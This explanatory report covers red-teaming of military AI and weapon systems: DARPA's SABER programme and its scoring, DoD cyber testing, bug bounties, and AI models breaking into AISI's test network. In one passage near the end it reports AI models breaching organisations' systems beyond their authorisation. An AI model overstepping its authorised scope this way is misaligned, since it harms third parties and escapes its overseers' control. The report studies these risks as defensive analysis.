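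- **Cyber** methods get into the computers that hold the data or the model, or that run it.
- **Electronic warfare** uses electromagnetic energy to disturb sensors and links.

DARPA wants the red team to combine these attacks into sequences. For example, the team might break into a vehicle's computer to copy its model, then use the copy to design a better pattern. Every sequence has to work through the AI. The team may break in to change what the model perceives so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. Otherwise, the team could win by ordinary hacking and learn nothing about the AI.

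The first exercise targets an autonomous ground vehicle driving cross-country to a goal. The blue team tries to raise its average speed and the red team tries to lower it. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar and radar, and DARPA has told bidders to plan for more than one sensor.

In the other exercise, the red team tries to lower the success rate of small drones on reconnaissance or strike missions. Engineers are adding AI to these drones so that they can finish a mission after jamming cuts them off from their operators. In Bastian's slides, the red team first removes the operator's control and then misleads the software that takes over. The AI that helps a drone withstand jamming may therefore make it easier to deceive, because no operator is left to notice the mistake.

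Bastian chose the two vehicles partly because they differ. The ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, so an attacker can guess where to put something for it to see, whereas the drone may approach from any direction. The drone also has fewer kinds of sensor and relies on natural light. Bastian reasons that methods that work on both should also work on other battlefield systems. This is plausible for the methods, but two vehicles are too few to show how vulnerable a third would be.

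#### Four levels of access

In its answers to bidders, DARPA said it would experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box access means partial knowledge of the system. DARPA did not define hidden-box access, but the bidder who asked had called it "no box", which suggests the attacker can't even query the model. DARPA also did not explain how white-box trials fit with the rule in its call for bids that the red team would receive no passwords or model settings in advance.

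Trying the same attack at several levels of access shows how well secrecy protects the model. If the attack works only with white-box access, keeping the model out of enemy hands is a real defence, but if it works just as well with hidden-box access, secrecy offers no protection and the weakness has to be fixed. The Marines had something like grey-box access, since they knew how the training data had been collected but not how the model worked.

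DARPA also plans to vary how subtle the attacks are, which matters when a person supervises the vehicle. It told bidders it would judge attacks partly by how they affect the decisions of a human "on-the-loop", someone who watches the system and can step in. An operator may take over if a drone veers off course, but may not if it reports a slightly wrong identification with high confidence.

One bidder asked DARPA whether the blue team would definitely train on data that the red team had poisoned. DARPA said it would test poisoned data pipelines but did not promise that the blue team would use the data. This makes the test more realistic, because a poisoning attack fails if the engineers throw the data out, and a test that forced them to use it would not show this.

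#### Experiments at months 1, 3, 6 and 9

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which sets a baseline. It then adds the new tools, and DARPA expects its score to be 10% above the baseline at month 3, 20% at month 6 and 40% at month 9.

Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the new tools can assess a system more effectively than one without them. Comparing month 9 with month 1 is a weak test of this, because the red team will have had eight more months to get to know the vehicle and might have improved even with its old tools. A second red team that kept the old tools throughout would show how much of the gain came from practice.

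The vehicle may also change, because DARPA told bidders that the blue team would receive feedback. The ground vehicle is also to face increasingly difficult terrain. Rough ground slows a vehicle even without an attack, so the red team needs to compare runs with and without an attack on the same terrain with the same software version.

#### What SABER leaves out

SABER covers AI that interprets sensor data, such as a model that finds vehicles in a picture. It leaves out generative models, which produce text or images. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative models but wasn't looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

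SABER doesn't fund work on defences. Its red team will report what it finds, but others will have to make the vehicles more robust. This keeps the attackers from going easy on defences they designed themselves, but SABER could end with a list of successful attacks and no evidence about which repairs would stop them.

Bidders could also assume that the vehicles would operate independently and not as a swarm, though DARPA left open the possibility of trying one.

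### How SABER scores its red team

DARPA calls its score AI red team effectiveness, or R for short:

R = 1 / (wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T is the time the red team takes to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is what the attack costs, both scaled from 0 to 1. The weights wP, wT and wC add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. A more damaging attack has a lower P, which makes R higher. R is also higher for quicker or cheaper attacks.

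For example, let the weights be 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, with T = 0.5 and C = 0.3. An attack that cuts the ground vehicle's speed from 10 miles per hour to 4 has P = 0.4, and

R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

If a better attack cuts the speed to 2 and takes the same time and money, P falls to 0.2 and R rises 33% to 1 / 0.3 = 3.33. That would beat the month 6 target but miss the month 9 target.

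The red team could reach the month 9 target of 3.5 by slowing the vehicle further, to about 1.7 miles per hour. It could also leave the speed at 4 miles per hour and make the attack faster and cheaper, until T and C add up to about 0.34 instead of 0.8. The vehicle would then be no slower than before, although an enemy might find the attack easier to afford. The rise in R alone doesn't show which of these happened.

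The formula can also give very different attacks the same score. With these weights, an attack that stops the vehicle completely but takes the maximum time and money scores 2, the same as one that has no effect, takes no time and costs nothing. DARPA says it designed the score to reveal trade-offs between attacks, not to pick a single winner. P, T and C show those trade-offs better separately than combined, and a commander deciding whether to rely on the vehicle would care most about P.

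Average speed is an incomplete measure of harm. Slowing down may be sensible when a vehicle's perception system is uncertain, but the score counts it as a success for the red team. An attack that makes a ditch look like level ground might hardly affect speed until the vehicle drives in. Bastian lists safety and navigation among the things an attack could affect, but the score for the ground exercise uses only speed.

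#### Two inconsistencies in the slides

Bastian's slides and the call for bids both date from 12 March 2025, but they give different measures for the drone exercise. In the slides, P is the failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. A stronger attack then raises P and lowers R, so the red team would lose points for it. In the call for bids, DARPA uses the same performance measure with and without an attack and tells the red team to reduce the drones' success rate.

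The table shows what this does to two attacks on a drone that normally completes 90% of its missions, with the same weights, time and cost as before:

| Success rate under attack | P (call for bids) | R (call for bids) | P (slides) | R (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.88 | 0.44 | 2.37 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0.78 | 1.70 |

Under the slides' definition, the weaker attack ranks higher. P could also exceed 1, although DARPA says it lies between 0 and 1. An attack that made every mission fail would give 100 ÷ 90 = 1.11. The definition in the call for bids is therefore the one that works, and the one in the slides is probably a mistake.

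The slides also call 1/R a "proxy measure for operational security risk", but 1/R gets smaller as attacks get better. In the ground-vehicle example, it falls from 0.4 to 0.3 when the red team learns to slow the vehicle further, which would wrongly imply that the vehicle had become safer. If anything, 1/R measures how well the vehicle resists attack, and R would be the more natural proxy for risk. The call for bids doesn't mention the proxy.

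Even R would measure risk only roughly, because it depends on the red team as well as the vehicle. DARPA acknowledges that R measures the performance of the government red team more directly than it measures risk. DARPA has also said that the weights may change between the exercises, so a higher R for the drones than for the ground vehicle wouldn't show that the drones were more vulnerable.

### SABER since the first contracts

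DARPA had told bidders to expect a November 2025 start, but the earliest recorded contracts date from February 2026. SAM Daily's contract notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems on 1 February. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists a Lockheed Martin contract from the same month, worth up to $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

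According to HigherGov, the BAE contract runs until the end of January 2028. That matches a 24-month programme that began in February 2026. On that schedule, the ground-vehicle experiments would take place in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. Three of the eight experiments should have taken place by early December 2026, unless the programme started late.

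SABER has a detailed plan for measuring attacks in the field, but a search for participants' results currently turns up only contract awards and company announcements, with no scores and no account of which attacks worked. The lack of published results is weak evidence either way, because much of the work is classified and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

The Army is already trying out vehicles of this kind. In November 2025, soldiers who play the enemy at the National Training Center in California used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise against other troops. A sergeant told DARPA that the system was "working very well for what we need it to". DARPA's account does not mention anyone trying to deceive the vehicles' sensors, so the exercise is better evidence that soldiers found them useful than that they can withstand such attacks.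 DARPA's published plans don't name the ground vehicle that SABER would attack, though one bidder assumed it would be a RACER vehicle.

RACER has also tested vehicles that work as a team. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a test at Fort Knox in October 2026 in which one vehicle scouted ahead while three others waited and then moved up to give cover and support. A human operator had to approve any shot. A team like this could be harder to fool than a single vehicle, because a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another. But it could be easier to fool if the other three act on whatever the scout reports. An exercise against vehicles that operate independently can't show which effect is larger.

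## Authorised hacking of weapons, networks and language models

SABER's red team is allowed to break into a vehicle's computer to mislead the AI, but not to take over the steering, as an enemy with that access would. AI-enabled weapons run on ordinary processors, receive software from suppliers and exchange data over networks, and an intruder who controls one of these may never need to fool the model. Armed forces therefore also have authorised hackers attack their systems by conventional means.

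### The American test sequence

Until recently, the Department of Defense divided this testing into six phases, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2023), its cybersecurity information centre. Testers first established the security requirements and mapped the ways an attacker could get in. Then they searched for weaknesses with the developer's cooperation and attacked the system as an enemy would. They did both in developmental testing and again in operational testing.

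Sarah Standard, who worked on cybersecurity in the Pentagon's developmental test office, illustrates the planning in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (2025) with an invented system that tracks and dispatches emergency vehicles. A gateway in each vehicle exchanges data with a hub in the cloud, and staff follow the vehicles on terminals.

The requirements give testers something to measure. One requirement in Standard is that the system must keep working after a break-in. To test this, somebody has to decide how long dispatchers can manage without knowing where the vehicles are, and that time limit becomes the pass mark.

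The map of ways in tells testers where to look first. Standard's example rates each entry point from 1 to 5, once for how feasible an attack would be and once for how capable the enemy is:

| Entry point | Feasibility | Enemy's capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's internal network | 4 | 5 | It cannot check who sent a message |
| USB ports on the terminals | 1 | 4 | The owner has disabled them and filled them with epoxy |
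| Suppliers of the gateway and terminals | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have already shown that such attacks work |

Testers then connect each entry point to the mission. For example, an intruder in the gateway could cut off location data and leave dispatchers unable to manage the fleet. Testers can find such connections through a "cyber table top", which the Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes as a wargame-like exercise about how cyber attacks would affect a mission. A programme can hold one before the system is finished and flaws become expensive to fix. For an AI-enabled weapon, the map should also include the training data and the computers that retrain the model.

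In the cooperative search, testers can ask the developer how the system works and don't have to hide. They give the developer a list of flaws to repair and save the later attackers time. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2014), wrote that the cooperative assessment could substitute for an attacker's reconnaissance when necessary.

In the final stage, the red team attacks while the users try to do their normal work. This tests whether anyone notices the intrusion, whether the mission continues and how the system recovers, whereas the earlier search for flaws showed what an intruder could get into. If the users notice nothing, the testers tell them about the intrusion so that the test can still show how they respond.

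The Marine Corps put an amphibious vehicle with a 30 mm cannon through both kinds of test. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the cooperative assessment took place in June 2024 and the attack in May 2025, after a trial with users that spring. Eleven months is long enough for a developer to make repairs, but also for new software to introduce flaws that the first team never saw.

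Partly for that reason, the department has dropped the six phases from developmental testing. DAU, the university that trains its weapons buyers and testers, announced the change and the end of some of the old terms. Standard's slides call the replacement "test-fix-test". The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* tells programmes to keep returning to the requirements, the threats and the map of ways in, and to test until they have found flaws, fixed them and verified the fixes. Operational testers have kept the older pair of tests, the cooperative and adversarial assessments. Both were still in the October 2025 handbook of the Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR (2025).

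### What testers found from 2012 to 2017

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is one of the fullest public accounts of such attacks. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied test reports on major weapons still in development. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have stopped a mission. GAO did not name the weapons, for security reasons.

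Testers often got in quickly with simple tools. One two-person team took an hour to enter a system and a day to gain full control of it. Another guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because the difference between hours and days to guess a password doesn't matter to an enemy with months to spare. That is a fair objection to ranking systems by speed, but the times do show how little skill an attacker needed. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default passwords, which the testers looked up online.

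Users often failed to notice the intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making its activity easy to detect. When testers rebooted a system to interrupt its work, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. On another system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had stopped looking at it. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

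AI could make intrusions even harder to notice. If a drone's software sometimes mistakes a tractor for a truck, its crew has little reason to suspect an intruder when it makes that mistake again.

Many flaws stayed in place after testers had reported them. One team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws in an earlier assessment, and used the others to take control of the system again. The programme's officials said they had worked out a solution but never applied it because of a contractor's error. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. The need to test fixes was a better reason for delay. Officials in one programme were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update on a complex weapon could take months.

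The testers also worked under limits that an enemy would not accept:

- Most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks. One team had only 41 hours with the system.
- One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack.
- Another team could not use classified networks in its attack, and some had to simulate the weapon's links to other systems.
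- Testers generally imitated enemies of low to moderate skill, and left out industrial control systems and counterfeit parts.

With so little time, testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws.

Some programme officials thought the tests were unfairly hard because the testers received more information about the system than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this information makes up for the testers having less time and money than an enemy. That reasoning is sound if the aim is to find flaws. It is less useful to a commander who wants to know how long a weapon would withstand attack, because nobody can say how many months of enemy effort a set of design documents would replace.

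GAO's examples came from individual weapons, and developers may have fixed the flaws before those weapons entered service. The tests also mostly reflect practices from before the department began tightening its rules in 2014.

### The newest results

DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems in its March 2026 annual report, which covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It judged 6 survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable, and attributed the failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable.

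The rise to 50% may be progress, but 12 systems are too few to be sure. If the true rate were still 30%, about one year in eight would produce 6 or more survivable systems out of 12 by chance. DOT&E also judges different systems each year, and its totals don't separate those that use AI from the rest.

Some networks and subsystems are still off-limits to cyber testers, as GAO had found earlier. DOT&E listed this among the limitations of the testing, which it considered fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. It recommended assessing the "software factories" that build military programs and the suppliers behind them. In Standard's hypothetical example, suppliers were the most dangerous entry point.

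DOT&E had no data on whether two new versions of the Tomahawk missile could survive a cyber attack, and too little data to judge the resilience of the architecture that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations.

Attackers can get into a weapon through its radio and radar receivers even if it has no internet connection. GAO pointed this out after several officials said their weapons were safer without one. DOT&E later reported that relatively simple cyber attacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions during fiscal year 2023. A drone that navigates by AI may need fewer radio links than one flown by a person, which would close off some of these routes, but it still has to receive orders and updates.

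### Paying outsiders for each flaw

Bug bounties invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay the first person to report each one. The owner lists the systems that hackers may attack and agrees not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. Unlike red teams, which are paid whether or not they find anything, bounty hunters who find nothing cost the owner almost nothing.

The Pentagon's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran for less than four weeks in 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, and they reported 138 flaws that the department accepted as genuine and new. The programme cost about $150,000. Roughly half of that went to the hackers, an average of about $540 per flaw. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, said that hiring a company to do a similar assessment would have cost more than $1 million.

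The comparison slightly overstates the bounty's value, because a company would have had to look everywhere it was told to, while bounty hunters choose where to look. A hunter who spends a month on a difficult flaw may lose the reward to a rival who reports it a day earlier, so hunters have good reason to look for common flaws that they can find quickly. The hackers in 2016 could also attack only a few public websites, and the department kept its mission-facing systems out of the programme.

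In 2019, the US Air Force let seven vetted outside hackers physically examine a unit from the F-15 fighter that collects video and sensor data in flight. They found serious flaws, including some that the Air Force had tried to fix after the same group's earlier tests. The unit was not installed in a working aircraft, so the test could not show what a pilot would have noticed.

Hack-A-Sat, a contest run by the US Air Force and Space Force, invited hackers to attack space systems. Its 2023 final used Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit, and an Italian team beat four others to win $50,000. The organisers had Moonlighter built as a target, so the contest is better evidence of the hackers' skill than of the security of satellites in military service.

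Britain's Ministry of Defence held its first bug bounty in 2021, with 26 hackers over 30 days. The group was much smaller than the Pentagon's 1,400, but a ministry can vet 26 people more thoroughly and may be willing to show them more.

Some programmes accept reports of flaws without paying for them. DC3's *Myte Byte* (2025), a bulletin from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, describes one that defence contractors can join voluntarily. Outside researchers look for flaws, and the centre passes their reports to the company. According to the bulletin, several reports in October 2025 concerned a critical flaw in a common make of firewall that could let an attacker run programs on it remotely. The flaw was already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so the researchers' contribution was to identify who still needed to fix it. The centre advised installing the latest approved software.

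These open programmes exclude classified networks and the software of weapons in service, which only cleared testers may attack. That rules out most of what an outsider would want to examine in military AI, including the model, its training data and the vehicle that carries it. Bounty hunters can still find flaws in a contractor's website or firewall that might let an intruder reach these targets.

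### AI systems that find and repair flaws

Human testers are expensive and work slowly, and software has begun to do parts of the job. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results for all the teams together:

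| Planted flaws | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, or 80% of those they found. DARPA says they repaired 68% of the flaws they identified, but 68% is the share of all 63. They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from American and South Korean universities and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

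That is far more than at the Cyber Grand Challenge, where machines proved flaws in a quarter of the programs, but in 2025 no rivals were defending the code.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. These discoveries are more useful to the programs' owners but harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many real flaws there were. If the systems were as good at finding real flaws as planted ones, finding 18 would suggest about 21 in all. The true number is probably higher, because real flaws in public code have already escaped the notice of everyone who worked on it, while planted ones are new and may look like the flaws the teams practised on.

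A military tester could plant flaws in the same way to measure how well a red team, human or automated, finds them. If the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones, a team that finds 9 of 10 and then reports a weapon clean gives better evidence than a team that only reports it clean.

### AI systems that break into networks

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and had automated protection on its machines and a separate computer for administrators. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find.

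The models had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. They started without login credentials and were told the goal but given no advice on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
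|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test for military networks that is too hard for today's attackers may likewise become too easy before the system enters service.

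Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- **Extra starting access.** An error in setting up the network's router let the models reach protected internal services at once. They should have had to break into the outer machines first.
- **No active defenders.** The automated protection was running, but no person or AI was watching for an intruder or responding to one.
- **Weaker settings.** AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent updates.
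- **No safeguards.** The models ran without the restrictions that normally stop them from helping with cyber attacks.

Because of the setup error, the test measured what the models could do from inside a network but gave no evidence about whether they could have got in. AISI plans to test models starting inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

The absence of defenders may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, averaging 100% against 94%, but about the same on evasion, averaging 52% against 51%. A run that lasts 15 or 40 hours gives alert defenders plenty of time to detect it, although GAO's testers stayed hidden for weeks from defenders who weren't looking for them.

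Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but the same model solved Zero Energy, a network that AISI calls hardened, every time. Both results can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the models had a head start in AISI's network. A claim that a military system withstood an AI attacker is therefore of little use without a description of the system's defences and the attacker's starting point.

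Zero Energy may also have been harder to attack than a typical network because it had no real users to make mistakes and no old equipment. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it might be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI noted that few organisations now keep everything on their own premises, as its imaginary company does. Closed military networks may be among the exceptions.

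### What cheap attackers change

At $168 a run, an armed force could attack 200 networks ten times each for $336,000, a little over twice the cost of Hack the Pentagon. That excludes building copies of the networks to attack safely and paying people to check what the attackers found. But the price of the attacks themselves would no longer limit testers to a few systems and leave them hoping that the others were similar.

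Time also becomes less of a constraint. The human team that had 41 hours with a weapon could look for only one or two ways in. In that time, GPT-6.2 Astra could finish two median runs in a row on a network like Zero Energy, or dozens at once on separate copies of the network. GPT-6 Astra's median run would not have finished. Running tests in parallel would help less with a ship or an aircraft, because physical equipment is harder to copy.

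The greatest benefit of an automated attacker is probably that it can retest every known flaw after each software update. Programme staff who had corrected only 1 flaw out of 20 would find out within days rather than at the next formal assessment. AI models need the same tests after retraining.

Ten runs by one model are less useful than one each by ten different attackers, because the model's runs can all miss the same weaknesses, just as allied red teams can. Testers therefore need models from several companies and some human attackers.

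Repairs could also fall behind the discovery of flaws. Britain has run two pilot schemes in which advanced AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A faulty repair is usually tolerable for a day in an office system but not in a missile, and some deployed weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places. If attackers find flaws in hours and engineers need months to test each patch, the list of known, unrepaired flaws will grow, and that list would be extremely useful to a spy.

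Automated attackers must also stay within their authorisation. ITPro reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. A person on a red team knows that the contractor's network is off-limits and can expect to be punished for entering it. For an automated attacker, testers need a barrier that works even if the software ignores its instructions. AISI disconnected the internet for its tests, which is simple for a simulation but difficult for a weapon that depends on outside links.

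### Misjudgements are harder to find than software flaws

A program can check whether an attack on Zero Energy succeeded, because the attacker either obtained the administrator's credential or didn't. An AI's misjudgements are rarely as easy to check, because the software can run as built, with no intruder, and still give a commander or a doctor bad advice that sounds sensible.

In a pilot that ended around the start of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office looked for such errors in language models that might help with military medicine. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. Humane Intelligence, which specialises in testing AI with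 large groups, ran the exercise without relying on hackers.

The participants tested three popular models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. The Pentagon counted more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. CDO Magazine called them 800 vulnerabilities in its headline, but a potential bias in a chatbot's advice is very different from an easily guessed password. The Pentagon's announcement didn't break the total down by model, task or severity.

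It is hard to judge from 800 findings how often the models fail without knowing the number of attempts. If each of 200 participants had tried 40 questions, 800 findings would mean a problem in 10% of them. With 400 questions each, the rate would be 1%. Even the true rate would not apply to ordinary work, because the participants were looking for failures.

Clinicians were a sensible choice of red team because many of these errors are visible only to someone who knows medicine. If a summary leaves out a patient's drug allergy, the text still reads well, so a hacker might never notice the omission. A doctor who had read the original note probably would. Two doctors may also disagree about whether an answer is wrong, whereas testers seldom disagree about whether a password was stolen.

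Repairing a language model also differs from repairing conventional software. In the AI Cyber Challenge, four teams produced one-line patches. After such a patch, an engineer can repeat the attack and run the program's usual tests. When a language model fails to account for allergies, there is no single line to correct. Its developer can retrain it or change its instructions, but either could alter its answers to unrelated questions, so testers have to repeat the other tests.

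The Pentagon expected to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. The datasets would quickly show whether a new model repeats an old mistake. But vendors who can see the test cases may train on them, and their models may then learn to handle only those cases, as KataGo did.

Automated red-teaming can easily produce more medical questions than 200 clinicians could, but deciding which answers are wrong is difficult. At five minutes per answer, a clinician would need more than 800 hours to check 10,000 answers. Another AI could check them, but it may have learned the same errors as the model it is checking.

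Testers can get round this by creating cases where they already know what the answer must contain. They can insert an allergy into a clinical note and check that the summary mentions it, or change only the patient's sex and see whether the advice changes when it shouldn't. A program can run thousands of these checks cheaply, as it can with planted software flaws. It will miss any kind of mistake the testers didn't anticipate, so clinicians still need time to explore the model freely.

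A network break-in is harder to distinguish from a bad decision by the model when an AI can act by itself. If a language model can change passwords or open files, an attacker who persuades it to make a bad decision has also broken into the network. A tester looking only for software flaws would find nothing to repair, and one grading only the model's answers might not notice which files it had opened.

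## How much a run of passed tests can prove

A drone that completes 60 test flights without a failure may still have a weakness that the tests didn't happen to reveal. The recogniser that missed trucks under one paint pattern in a thousand had this kind of weakness.

### The bound from a clean record

A clean record does rule out high failure rates. If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean flights is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

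*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

For 60 flights without a failure, the bound is 4.9%, or 49 failures in 1,000 missions. If the drone's failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of 60-flight trials would have no failures. The chance that the drone's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

Higher standards need many more flights, and a single failure raises the number further:

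| Success rate to show | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The same arithmetic applies to an attacker's successes. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network in all 12 runs. This shows a success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, but does not prove that the rate is 100%.

Flights on one afternoon share the same light, weather and ground, so testers may learn little more about the drone from 60 of them than from a handful. Testers can also mislead themselves by restarting the count after each failure without repairing anything. Even a bad drone will eventually complete 60 clean flights in a row if they keep flying it.

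### Why an adaptive enemy breaks the bound

The bound assumes that future flights will resemble the tested ones, and an enemy tries to make them different. KataGo's long record of wins was good evidence that it would beat ordinary opponents, but almost no evidence that it would beat the attacker that later defeated it.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption matters. Its method for deciding when to stop testing works because the chance of meeting a new type of failure can only fall as testers discover more types, so any upper limit on that chance earlier in testing still holds later. If the chance could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, past results would be no guide to future ones, and no method could work.

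A real enemy can change the odds of failure only so far, because it has limited paint, jammers and time. The bound also remains useful for failures that an enemy can't influence, such as an engine that stops by itself. But testers have to count these separately from failures that an enemy could cause at will, because a single rate for both would soon be wrong.

Replacing ordinary test flights with attacks doesn't solve the problem. A red team adapts as it goes, so 60 failed attacks are closer to one long search than to 60 independent trials, and the enemy will search differently.

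### Estimating what testers haven't found

When tests do produce failures, testers can use them to estimate the chance of seeing a new type. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

types of failure seen exactly once ÷ number of attempts.

If a red team makes 200 attack attempts and sees 12 types of failure only once each, the chance that its next attempt will reveal a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate treats one of the 200 attempts, chosen at random, as if it hadn't happened yet. The chance that this attempt is the only example of some type is 12 in 200, and that type would have been new to a team that had seen only the other 199 attempts.

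Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it many randomly altered inputs. After 12 hours of one trial on an image-processing library, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had come up only once. That put the estimated chance of a new path on the next input at about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, the estimate was below 1 in a million.

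The fuzzer never crashed the library, but the estimate was still useful. The first crash would also count as a new type of behaviour, so a crash could be no more likely than new behaviour of any kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about any test campaign that finds no errors. Drone testers could likewise count distinct manoeuvres as well as failures. If they counted only failures, 200 attempts without one would give a Good-Turing estimate of zero, whereas the 3/*n* rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

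The estimate holds only for the same testers using the same methods. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the formula to beta testers' reports to estimate how likely the next user is to meet an unknown defect. When the formula is applied to a fuzzer, the estimate covers only the fuzzer's random inputs. The red team's 6% therefore applies to its own next attempt, and an enemy with a different jammer might find a new type of failure immediately.

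The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%. The estimate was too low in 43% of individual samples, so a force shouldn't treat 6% as a maximum.

Li and colleagues' method gives an upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure, at a chosen level of confidence, and the limit stays valid however often testers check it before deciding to stop. But the method needs a lot of data. They tried it on records of real sessions with AI coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 types of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new type was below 10%.

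Both methods depend on what counts as a new type of failure. If engineers treat striped and swirled trucks as one type, the estimate falls, even though a repair for stripes may do nothing about swirls. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if existing repairs wouldn't prevent it, which avoids this problem. Neither method accounts for harm, so a missed truck and a strike on a school bus would each count as one type.

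### Why testers can't check every input

Taddeo and colleagues argue that testers can't remove this uncertainty by checking every case. To be sure that an AI system is robust, they would have to try every possible alteration of its inputs and see how far each one changed the output. For example, if each pixel in a 100-pixel patch of a drone's camera image can be slightly brighter, slightly darker or unchanged, the patch has 3^100 possible versions, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a billion versions a second would need more than a billion trillion times the age of the universe to check them all.

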